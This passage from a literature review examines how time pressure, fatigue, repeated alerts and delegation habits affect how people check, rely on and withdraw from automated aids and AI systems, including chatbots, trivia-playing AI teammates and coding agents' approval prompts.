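The puzzles had a definite best answer, and participants finished most of them in about a minute. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) studied a longer decision. In the study, 393 people acted as city councillors and decided whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated in exchange for an end to lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and each wrote an essay defending their decision.

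Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. The shorter limit was about half the 20 minutes that people took on average in a pilot without a limit. Participants could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of the session, the last third, the whole session or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgments of their trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented claims. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory, for up to one point per document.

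| Chatbot available | Early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall score, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall score, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

Starting with the chatbot helped people who had 10 minutes and seemed to hurt those who had 30. There is strong evidence that the effect of access depended on the time available (p < 0.001), but the comparisons between individual groups are less certain. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access reliably outscored those with late access, but not those who never had the chatbot. With 30 minutes, essay scores did not reliably differ between any two groups. However, people with continuous access remembered less of the documents than people who never had the chatbot, and people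 with early access showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Comparing the early and late groups best isolates the effect of order, because both had the chatbot for a third of the session and worked alone for the rest. The early group with 30-minute sessions had 20 minutes to think independently after losing the chatbot, but scored only 0.7 points higher than the early group with 10-minute sessions. Among people with late access, the longer session raised the score by 3.9 points.

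Zhi and colleagues suggest that starting with the chatbot anchored people to an initial view of the problem. When given 30 minutes instead of 10, people who started alone used about two more arguments that the chatbot had not mentioned to them, while people who started with the chatbot used hardly any more. In the 30-minute sessions, people who had the chatbot throughout also opened fewer documents while writing than people who never had it (an average of 2.4, against 3.6).

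But relatively few people used the chatbot to make the decision for them. Many asked it to summarise documents or clarify details. Reading less could explain the lower recall and the shortage of original arguments, even if the chatbot's view of the case didn't particularly influence them. Anchoring and reading less are hard to separate here, because a summary both suggests what matters and gives people less reason to open the document.

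The results also differ from what the explanation predicts about time. If hurry makes people keep the first answer, they should be able to move away from it when they are not rushed. People who started with the chatbot and had 30 minutes had plenty of time to do so but mostly did not, so whatever held them back did not depend on a deadline.

The late group fits the explanation better. With only 10 minutes, people added an average of 0.7 arguments to their essays once the chatbot became available, and 38% reported using it little or not at all. With 30 minutes, people could still revise a position they had committed to, and some used the chatbot to look for what they had missed. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. The late group's essays were less one-sided than those of people who never had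 the chatbot, though they contained about as many arguments.

Participants in all groups rated their own critical thinking nearly the same, so anyone who had worked less thoroughly because of when they used the chatbot probably wouldn't have known it. When testing the chatbot, Zhi and colleagues had found no misstatements in its replies. The experiment therefore measures how well people reasoned with sound help, and can't show whether starting with a chatbot makes people worse at catching its mistakes.

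### Time to look and time to decide

The results from Rosbach's pathologists appear to contradict the explanation. They estimated the share of tumour cells before they saw the software's figure, yet their estimates moved further towards it with a countdown than without one. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that their confidence hardly changed (3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, on a five-point scale).

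However, the pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier. Few people could remember 20 percentages for that long, so the software's figure was probably the only answer a pathologist had in mind when she saw an image again. If so, the aid effectively answered first, and the result fits the explanation. The important factor would then be which answer a person has in mind when she starts to decide, and researchers can't always tell this from the order in which people recorded their answers.

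The pathologists' countdown also limited how long they could look at the image. For people who answer before the aid, having less time to look and having less time to decide could have opposite effects. A shorter look makes their first answer less reliable, which gives them more reason to revise it towards the aid's, while a rushed decision leaves them less time to revise it.

A simple model shows how the two could combine. Let P be the variance of the person's errors and A the variance of the aid's. If neither tends to err in one direction and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate mixture of the two estimates gives the aid's a weight of P / (P + A). Suppose that in the time available she completes only a share s of that adjustment. The actual weight on the advice is then

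s × P / (P + A).

If a person and an aid are equally accurate, and she completes a share s = 0.8 of the adjustment when unhurried, she gives the aid's answer a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If a shorter look at the evidence doubles the variance of her errors, the weight rises to 0.53. If she can look for as long as she likes but a rushed decision cuts s to 0.5, the weight falls to 0.25. With both limits it is 0.33, which is still below 0.40. But if the rush cuts s only to 0.7, the weight with both limits is 0.47. A single countdown over the whole task could therefore raise or lower reliance, depending on whether it disrupts her look at the evidence or her adjustment more.

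The experiments provide stronger evidence for an effect of time to decide than for an effect of time spent looking at the problem first. Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI system less when they had less time to weigh its suggestion, but the effect of time spent on the problem beforehand varied with the task. Hua's participants, who had unlimited time to decide, deferred to the system in about half of their disagreements with it, regardless of how briefly they had looked at the problem.

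The model could also explain the awkward result from the alien puzzles, where people who had answered first agreed with more poor advice when they had a time limit. The limit applied both while they worked out an answer and while they reconsidered it. Swaroop and colleagues did not vary the time pressure separately at each stage, and they suggest that the result depended on how pressed people felt at each one. A harder test of the explanation would let people study the evidence without a time limit and record an answer, then give them only a few seconds to respond to the aid. If they still moved further towards the aid's answer than people with no deadline, poorer evidence could not be the reason.

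## Does tiredness weaken checking?

Fatigue can mean a lack of sleep, the effect of spending hours on one task, or the effect of making many decisions or seeing many alerts in a row. These conditions can occur separately, as when a well-rested doctor has dismissed forty alerts since breakfast. A sleepy doctor might fail to take in a reading, whereas one who has seen a long run of alerts might decide that they aren't worth reading.

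### A night without sleep

The researchers who ran the spacecraft experiments described earlier also tested sleep loss. They had 32 engineering students supervise the same simulated system twice, a week apart. One session began at 10 a.m. and the other at 4 a.m., after the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half of the students had the daytime session first. In each session they diagnosed faults by hand for 40 minutes, worked with an aid for two hours, and then worked by hand again for 40 minutes. For half of the students the aid only diagnosed faults, and for the other half it also carried out repairs.

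The students felt much sleepier at night (4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 by day), but they checked the aid more thoroughly. They opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer to decide. Sleepiness alone could explain the slower decisions, but not the extra readings they opened.

Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who met it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night (exact test, p ≈ 0.04). This comparison is between different students, but the figures on checking compare the same students by day and by night, and they show the same pattern. The seven who followed the aid by day had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who caught the error had opened them all.

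The researchers had thought that sleepy people might save effort by checking less, as operators in earlier work had done when monitoring a system. To explain why the students checked more instead, they drew on a theory by the psychologist G. R. J. Hockey, in which tired people work harder at their most important task and let lesser tasks slip. The students reported more effort at night, and they were slower to click on an icon that appeared at random, especially as the night went on. But they recorded carbon dioxide levels as punctually as by day. The researchers also suggest that sleep-deprived people may take fewer risks, or that the students may have checked more to stay awake. If the students were checking to stay awake, tired people with more work to do might not check more.

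After the aid was removed, students whose aid had carried out the repairs took longer to find faults by hand at the end of the night session than at the end of the day session. Students whose aid had only diagnosed the faults showed no such slowdown. The evidence for this pattern is borderline (p = 0.05), but it matters for withdrawal because a person who stops using an aid has to do its work herself.

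As before, an alarm announced every fault and the students knew they should check every diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows that sleepy people can verify an aid's output when prompted. It doesn't show that they would notice a problem without a prompt, and the slower clicks on the icon are a reason to doubt that they would.

Sleep loss may also make it harder to respond to a change in circumstances. *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations* describes a Washington State University study of 26 healthy adults, half of whom were deprived of sleep for 62 hours, using a simple task that required people to adapt to new information. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making* quotes one of the researchers, Hans Van Dongen, as concluding that a sleep-deprived brain "simply can't process feedback". That is a strong claim to base on 13 sleep-deprived people, and the task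 did not involve an aid. If it is right, sleep loss could impair people's ability to stop relying on an aid more than their ability to check a single output, because they need to learn from feedback that the aid has become less reliable.

### Long hours on one task

Reichenbach and colleagues had half of their students work with the spacecraft aid for 30 minutes and the other half for two hours before it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. They expected students to check less as they saw more correct diagnoses. But students in the longer sessions did not reliably check less from one half-hour to the next, and 5 of 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of 44 in the shorter sessions. With so few errors, only a large difference would have been detectable. Two hours may also not have tired the students much, since students in the sleep-loss experiment felt no sleepier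 after more than three hours of daytime work than at the start.

Over-reliance on AI advice grew during a session in one experiment. Participants in such experiments often make 20 to 50 decisions in a row, so Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* whether the long series itself makes people rely too much on the aid. They asked 47 participants to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. A simple AI model's prediction appeared above each biography, and one prediction in every block of five was wrong. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did five at a time, with at least an hour between sessions.

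Among people who completed the whole task in one session, agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, based on the fitted trend. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. By a rough calculation from the trends, their agreement with correct predictions also rose, by about 8 percentage points. Since four-fifths of the predictions were correct, participants probably became slightly more accurate overall, even though they accepted more of the model's errors.

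Splitting the long series into short sessions did not clearly reduce over-reliance, as it should have if tiredness had led people to accept these errors. Averaged over the whole series, over-reliance did not differ reliably between the two arrangements, and in the analysis of trends it was higher with short sessions. But the researchers divided only 47 people among four groups, because they also varied whether the model explained its predictions. Participants in the short sessions complained about how many there were, so this arrangement may not have been much less tiring. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people had become complacent through tiredness or had come to trust the model. Practice could also explain some of the gain in speed.

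Experiments with long series may therefore overstate how often people accept an aid's errors in ordinary use, where they might consult it only a few times a day. This would distort estimates of the overall rate of over-reliance more than comparisons between two conditions with equally long series.

### Many decisions in a row

The theory of ego depletion is a popular explanation for poor decisions late in the day. According to the theory, people have a limited supply of self-control and use some of it up when they resist an impulse or force themselves to concentrate, which leaves less for the next task. If this is right, someone who has spent the morning on hard decisions should find it harder to resist accepting an aid's answer. Experimenters test the theory by giving one group a task that demands self-control and another group an easier version, then comparing the groups on a second demanding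 task.

A 2010 meta-analysis estimated that people given a hard first task did worse on the next task than people given an easy one, by 0.62 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a person given the easy task would outperform a person given the hard one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Large replications found much smaller effects. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15).

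Critics objected that the 2016 replication used an unusual procedure. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues therefore asked specialists to propose tasks typical of the research for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). In some of the 36 laboratories, for example, participants wrote a story, either freely or without the letters A and N, and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. The project tested 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14), or about 52% on the scale above.

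There may still be a very small effect. When the researchers included the 30% of participants they had excluded under rules set in advance, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) reports an effect of 0.10 among 1,775 people at 12 laboratories, who did different tasks.

The demanding tasks in the experiment by Vohs and colleagues lasted only 5 to 15 minutes. Participants found them much harder than the easy versions (by 1.64 standard deviations) but felt only a little more tired (by 0.24). The replications are good evidence against a rapid loss of self-control, but they provide little evidence about self-control at the end of a ten-hour shift.

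Field studies of decision fatigue cover whole shifts, but researchers usually cannot control who gets which case. In the best-known example, judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break, though critics argued that the effect was probably overestimated. Other studies have reported that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, object that researchers seldom specify in advance what a tired person will do, so they can count both a judge's refusal and a doctor's prescription as signs of fatigue.

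Andersson and colleagues published their predictions and methods before obtaining the data, which covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. Nurses on the line rate how urgently each caller needs care, and they take calls in an essentially random order. For part of the afternoon, nurses who had worked for an average of 6.5 hours took calls alongside colleagues who had worked for about half an hour. The researchers predicted that the tired nurses would more often give their own usual rating for the type of complaint, and would give higher urgency ratings to be safe.

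Neither prediction held. The tired nurses' odds of giving their usual rating were 1.07 times those of their fresher colleagues (95% credible interval 0.94 to 1.20), and their urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher. When the researchers compared calls just before and just after a break, the differences were small and in the opposite direction to both predictions. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

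In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. This difference resembles decision fatigue, but it is not good evidence that the nurses' judgment changed, because the callers may also differ between night and day, as hospital cases can.

A nurse who falls back on her usual rating is like a person who accepts an aid's recommendation, since both save effort by taking a ready-made answer. The tired nurses showed little sign of falling back on their usual ratings more often. But the researchers did not measure whether the ratings were correct, so tired nurses could have overrated some callers and underrated others without changing the average much.

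### Ignoring repeated alerts

Medical software interrupts clinicians with alerts about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of them, and many people blame "alert fatigue". In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two explanations for this fatigue. Clinicians may receive more information than they can sort through, or they may respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

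To test these explanations, Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of reminders, such as those for vaccinations, and almost no drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who received two more per visit than a colleague would accept about half as large a share (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

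Tiredness from overwork doesn't explain these results well, because clinicians with more visits did not accept fewer reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time. However, Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians' response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so clinicians may respond less to some alerts over time.

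The link with repetition could also arise because ignoring reminders causes repeats. If a clinician ignores a vaccination reminder, the software may show it again at the next visit. Clinicians who ignore more reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, even if repetition had no effect on their behaviour.

Clinicians can keep responding to an alert for years if it tells them something useful. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a warning that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the other figures imply that they accepted 96% when the patient had not. Tiredness can't easily explain a difference that depends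 on the patient's history. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again, though the figures don't show whether they were right.

Ignoring most alerts can be sensible. If one alert in 100 is useful and each takes 20 seconds to assess, a clinician spends about 33 minutes finding the useful one. That is worthwhile if it prevents a death but probably not if it prevents a mild rash. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said staff did not rely on the alerts in their record system and so felt no fatigue from them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against using overrides to measure fatigue, since a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or she already knows about the exception.

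Ignoring unhelpful alerts is sensible, but it can become a dangerous habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that clinicians who get used to overriding false alarms may overlook a real one. Rest would not solve this, because a rested clinician would have the same habit. To tell habit from tiredness, researchers could classify alerts as useful or useless and compare how clinicians respond to each kind at the start and end of a shift. If tiredness is the cause, clinicians should dismiss more of the useful alerts towards the end, whereas habit should produce much the same pattern throughout the shift.

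A clinician who dismisses every alert rejects all of the aid's output, and so makes no commission errors but misses every real warning. If the habitual click is "accept" instead, as it may be when an AI agent asks permission for each action, the user approves the aid's errors too.

### How much of the evidence concerns an aid's errors?

The three replications of ego depletion tested more than 7,400 people, but none of their tasks involved catching an aid's mistakes. Andersson and colleagues did not examine how nurses responded to wrong advice. Ancker and colleagues could not tell how many dismissals were mistakes, because they had about 1.6 million alerts, too many to review by hand. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with wrong predictions, but could not separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of growing trust.

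The most direct evidence is the sleep-loss experiment, in which 32 students each saw one wrong diagnosis. The share who followed it was 37.5 percentage points lower at night, though by a rough calculation the true difference could be from about 10 to 65 points. This is evidence that tired people do not always check less, but the students had effort to spare for checking. A doctor at the end of a night shift with patients still waiting may have none, and the experiment did not combine sleep loss with a heavier workload.

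## Once a decision has been handed over, do people take it back?

In most of the experiments described so far, people were shown a recommendation and asked for an answer. In a standing delegation, the aid keeps deciding without anyone asking the person whether it should. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) treats delegating a whole task as different from taking advice, because the system may also plan and carry out actions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly separates choosing an advisor to consult from authorising it to act. This kind of delegation has been studied less, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most studies record what people intend or say they do rather than what they do when a decision matters.

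The available experiments show that people do stop relying on an aid, particularly when they can see its errors and regularly have to choose whether to keep it. They often stop at the wrong time, and there is very little evidence on how being hurried or busy affects this.

### The appeal of an override

People delegate more readily if they can overrule the aid. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 people run simulated firms. Each firm competed with one other, and buyers chose the cheaper one. Participants played five games of many rounds each. Before each game, 200 of them could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Half of these 200 could not change their choice until the game ended. In each round, the other half saw the algorithm's price already filled in and could replace it.

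Averaged over the five games, 53% of people used the algorithm when the choice was binding and 82% did when they could override it. But those who could override it often did. Depending on the game, they kept the algorithm's high price 50% to 79% of the time and raised its low price 32% to 43% of the time. If they followed about two-thirds of its recommendations overall, the algorithm determined about 55% of the override group's prices (0.82 × 0.67), compared with 53% in the binding group, so allowing overrides probably left few extra decisions to the algorithm. Some of the extra users may only have wanted to see its advice, since they could ignore it.

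Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a similar pattern in forecasting in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). According to Normann and colleagues, people who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts used it more, but their frequent adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes the appeal to a greater sense of control, because people feel able to correct the algorithm's errors. Just being able to see an algorithm's choices may have a similar effect. In a study of more than 1,000 people, described in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), participants were more willing to let an algorithm pick shares if they would see its choices before the money was invested.

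In the pricing experiment, participants saw every price before it took effect, so they had a regular opportunity to override it. Someone who switches on a junk-mail filter can also override it, but only if she thinks to open the junk folder. Being able to override the filter may persuade her to delegate even if she never does so.

### Staying with the first choice

People often stick with their first decision about whether to delegate. Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a co-author studied this using choices between lotteries as a simple model of automated investment advice. According to a short summary by the Swiss research institute TWI, most participants were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that predicted what they would pick from their earlier choices. In later rounds,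 participants mostly kept to their initial decision.

People may keep to a choice for reasons other than inertia. Someone who wants the highest average payoff has good reason to keep using an algorithm that delivers it, and people who preferred to choose for themselves were persistent too. To isolate inertia, researchers have to set the starting arrangement themselves and see whether people keep it. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article on whether consumers prefer a human or an algorithm to decide, found that people tended to stay with the default, so their preferences depended partly on which one they were first assigned. At least some persistence is therefore due to the starting arrangement, although opinions about who should decide may be easier to shift than a habit of use.

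Slow learning could also keep people relying on an aid when they should stop. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to work with a simulated AI system on grammar, travel plans and questions about images. The system's accuracy differed between tasks, and participants stated how accurate they thought it was. Their estimates partly carried over between tasks. Participants whose estimates were 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. As they saw the system's results, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory prescribes. These beliefs were the main influence on whether they accepted the system's output or acted alone.

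A simple calculation shows how such slow learning could delay withdrawal. Suppose that a person believes an aid is right 90% of the time and gives that belief the weight of 20 past cases. The aid then deteriorates until it is right only half the time. She would be right 70% of the time on her own, so she should withdraw once her estimate falls below 70%. If she weighs every case equally, her estimate after seeing n more results will be, on average,

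0.5 + 0.4 × 20 / (20 + n).

This reaches 70% after 20 results. If each revision is only half as large as it should be, her estimate is approximately

0.5 + 0.4 × √(20 / (20 + n)),

which takes about 60 results to reach 70%. Halving the size of each revision triples the delay.

The calculation includes only the results she sees. If she looks at one output in ten, the aid makes about 200 decisions before she should withdraw, and about 600 before a slow learner does. Biswas and colleagues studied decisions people made one at a time, so their participants had a reason to pay attention. In a standing delegation, a person may see so few results that how fast she learns from them hardly matters.

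### Leaving too soon

People can also abandon an aid they should have kept. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises their research and a later study by Prahl and Van Swol as showing that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgment. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people also lose confidence in an AI system faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistakes. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time and a person 80%, abandoning the algorithm after one error leads to about ten extra mistakes in the next hundred decisions.

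This seems to conflict with the finding that people revise their beliefs too slowly. One possible explanation is that they expect too much of the algorithm at first. Someone who thinks an algorithm never makes mistakes has to abandon that belief after a single error, whereas someone who expects it to fail one time in ten learns little from the first failure. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* also mentions inflated expectations as a possible cause.

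In the lottery experiments, people were also more likely to stop delegating after a payoff of zero, though only with the algorithm that tried to predict their choices. A zero payoff is poor evidence that an algorithm chose badly, because a lottery with an 80% chance of winning pays nothing one time in five, even if it was the best one on offer.

The pricing experiment shows how a bad outcome can mislead people about whether to keep an aid. When the choice to use the algorithm was binding, participants earned these average profits per round, in the experiment's currency.

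| | Opponent used the algorithm | Opponent set prices by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Participant used the algorithm | 120 | 57 |
| Participant set prices by hand | 95 | 50 |

Using the algorithm was more profitable on average whatever the opponent did. Yet its use in this group fell by about 5 percentage points with each game, compared with about 2 points when people could override it. Normann and colleagues attribute part of the decline to opponents who repeatedly undercut the algorithm. It charged a high price until a rival undercut it, then dropped to a low price, and raised its price again once both firms had charged the low price. Some opponents exploited this cycle, although they would have earned more by keeping their own prices high. Users who faced such an opponent earned only about 21 per round. Switching to manual pricing would have lowered their expected earnings, but after such a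 game they could easily blame the algorithm.

These averages come from people who chose whether to use the algorithm, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways. The extra profit came from buyers, who paid more when both firms used the algorithm.

People may stop using an automated aid too soon or too late depending on which of its errors they see. Someone with a junk-mail filter immediately sees an advertisement that it lets through, but she may never find out that it hid a message from her bank. She could switch off a useful filter because of a few harmless advertisements, or keep one that is losing important messages.

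### Muting a teammate

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measures withdrawal of delegation unusually directly, using a quiz tournament. Twenty-three experienced trivia players formed nine teams. For each game, a team picked two AI systems from a pool of 16 to play alongside its human members. A moderator read each question as a series of clues that became easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt to answer. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and barred the whole team from that question.

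The AI players could answer without anyone's permission, but between questions a team could mute one for the rest of the game. A team therefore kept delegating to an AI player by leaving it active, and withdrew that delegation by muting it. In one game, an AI player heard the beginning of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute that player.

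Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting their AI players at times than they would have by leaving them active throughout. The teams achieved 79% of the gain that perfectly timed muting would have produced. They muted less when an AI player had recently been accurate, and more on topics where the AI players were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early.

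The 73% figure makes the teams look slower to react than they were. Gor and colleagues chose the best moment to mute each AI player using complete knowledge of the questions and of how the player would answer them. If a player was going to lose points from its third question onwards, the best moment to mute it was before that question, when the team had no sign of trouble. A team that waited for evidence would always have been late by this standard. A fairer comparison would be with the best rule a team could follow using only the answers it had heard so far.

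The early mutings were rarer but missed the best moment by more, an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. Gor and colleagues also report that mutings came 3.4 questions too early on average, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 18% of mutings were 9.8 questions early and the rest were on time or late, the average could be at most about 1.8 questions early. The researchers may have calculated the figures from different sets of decisions.

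Muting a good AI player too early can be harder to correct than keeping a poor one too long. A team keeps hearing a poor player's mistakes and can still mute it, but after muting a good player, the team no longer hears the answers it would have given. In the tournament, teams lost only some of this information, because muted players still offered suggestions on bonus questions, where the humans made the final decision.

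Teams handled those suggestions well. They answered each bonus question themselves before seeing what the AI players proposed. They gave up a correct answer for an AI player's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where that could happen, and failed to adopt an available correct answer in 3.9% of the cases where they had been wrong. These rates can't be compared directly with the timing of mutings, because Gor and colleagues judged the answers by whether they were right and the mutings against perfect foresight. The teams also had an easier task on the bonus questions, since they only had to choose between answers to one question rather than predict how an AI player would do on all the questions still to come.

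The tournament made it easier than usual to take a decision back, because everyone heard each wrong answer, the penalty was immediate, and the teams could reconsider after every question. The players were under the pressure of live competition, but nobody varied that pressure, so the results can't show how it affected when they took decisions back.

### Being asked again

People switch often when they have to choose at every step. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied eight chess club members who shared each move with an AI system. On every turn, players chose either to name the type of piece and let the system move it, or to let the system name the type and make the move themselves. They switched arrangements on 133 of the 381 turns analysed (35%).

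Players looked over more of the board before switching. Nargund and colleagues had predicted that gaze would differ because they expected people to deliberate more before changing their level of control. However, the 381 turns came from only eight people, and the games varied from 19 to 115 moves, so a few players could have strongly influenced the result. Players also had little trust in the system, which may have made them more willing to switch than satisfied users would be. And since the system contributed to every move in both arrangements, nobody could withdraw from it completely.

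Only three of the eight players behaved as they had said they would when asked beforehand about their preferred role. This supports the complaint that too much research on delegation relies on stated intentions.

A scheduled chance to revise an aid can help even if people can't intervene while it is running. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studied 460 people in groups of four. Each person received 40 coins, and the group had to pay 80 into a common fund over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing whatever its members had left. Some participants programmed a software agent to pay for them and could not change it during the game, but were then unexpectedly allowed to reprogram it for a second game.

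When the agents could pay zero, two or four coins a round, groups that delegated paid an average of 91.8 coins in the first game, well above the 80 they needed. After reprogramming, the average fell to 79.9. People had corrected the waste, but with an average just below the target, some groups must have missed it. Terrucha and colleagues attribute near misses to imprecise instructions that nobody could correct during play. When participants had finer control over the payments, groups that played for themselves reached the target more often than groups that delegated, in both games. Near the end, they could see how much was missing and adjust their payments.

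### How people supervise coding agents

In ordinary use, people often decide how often an aid should ask for their approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it asks for approval by default before running commands or changing files. The company says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can turn the prompts off, which replaces many single approvals with a standing delegation.

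Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how users' oversight of an AI agent changes with experience, among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These are a company's figures about its own product. Anthropic sees the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may simply be changing the default settings to suit themselves, according to the text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The people who reached 750 sessions may also have liked working this way from the start, while those who didn't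 may have stopped using the product.

More interruptions do not necessarily mean closer checking. A new user who approves each action has less need to interrupt, because she can refuse a bad one, while a user who has turned approval off can stop it only by interrupting. She may also interrupt to add information or change the task, even when the agent has made no mistake. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests, which is also ambiguous because it could reflect careless approval or an agent that usually asks to do sensible things.

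The share of sessions that run without approval also does not show how often people withdraw. Let s be the chance that someone who approves actions manually turns automatic approval on before her next session, and e the chance that someone who has it on turns it off. If these chances stay constant, the share of sessions with automatic approval eventually settles at

s / (s + e).

The share is 40% both when s = 0.4 and e = 0.6 and when s = 0.004 and e = 0.006. In the first case, people constantly reconsider the delegation and typically go back to manual approval after one or two sessions. In the second, they almost never reconsider it and keep automatic approval for about 167 sessions on average. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to report how often users go back to manual approval, preferably along with whether the agent had recently made a mistake.

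### Taking back the wheel under load

The closest evidence on cognitive load comes from driving with automated steering and braking. Wagner (2023), in *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation*, ran two online experiments. Participants were shown something to remember, watched a simulated automated drive, and then answered a question about what they had memorised. During the drive they decided whether and when to take manual control. In the first experiment they faced an ambiguous hazard on the road, and in the second the automated system failed.

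In both experiments, the effect of load on takeovers depended on whether load had just changed sharply and on how far participants had progressed through the session. Performance and accuracy shifted around sudden changes between low and high load. The result needs repeating, because interactions between several factors arise by chance more easily than a simple difference between busy and idle drivers. Still, it suggests that an experimenter who keeps load constant may miss some of its effects.

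An earlier simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues (2012), which Wagner summarises, also points to sudden changes. Drivers played twenty questions as they approached a critical incident. Those who had been using automation slowed down less effectively than those who drove manually. Merat and colleagues suggested that the workload was manageable until the drivers using automation had to deal with the incident and take back control at the same time.

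The same problem could arise with a decision aid, because giving it up means extra work, which busy people are least able to take on. Someone with a full diary who suspects that her junk-mail filter is losing messages would have to sort her mail by hand if she switched it off. She might keep the filter for that reason alone, even if she were sure it was faulty.

Other features of driving are less comparable to using a filter. A road hazard demands a response within seconds, so load can delay the driver's reaction or make it worse. A faulty filter demands no immediate response, so its owner can go months without asking whether to keep using it, and load may prevent her from ever asking. Braking for one hazard and then switching the automation back on is also closer to an override than a withdrawal. Wagner's second experiment is the better comparison, because a system failure gives the driver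 a reason to stop relying on the system altogether.

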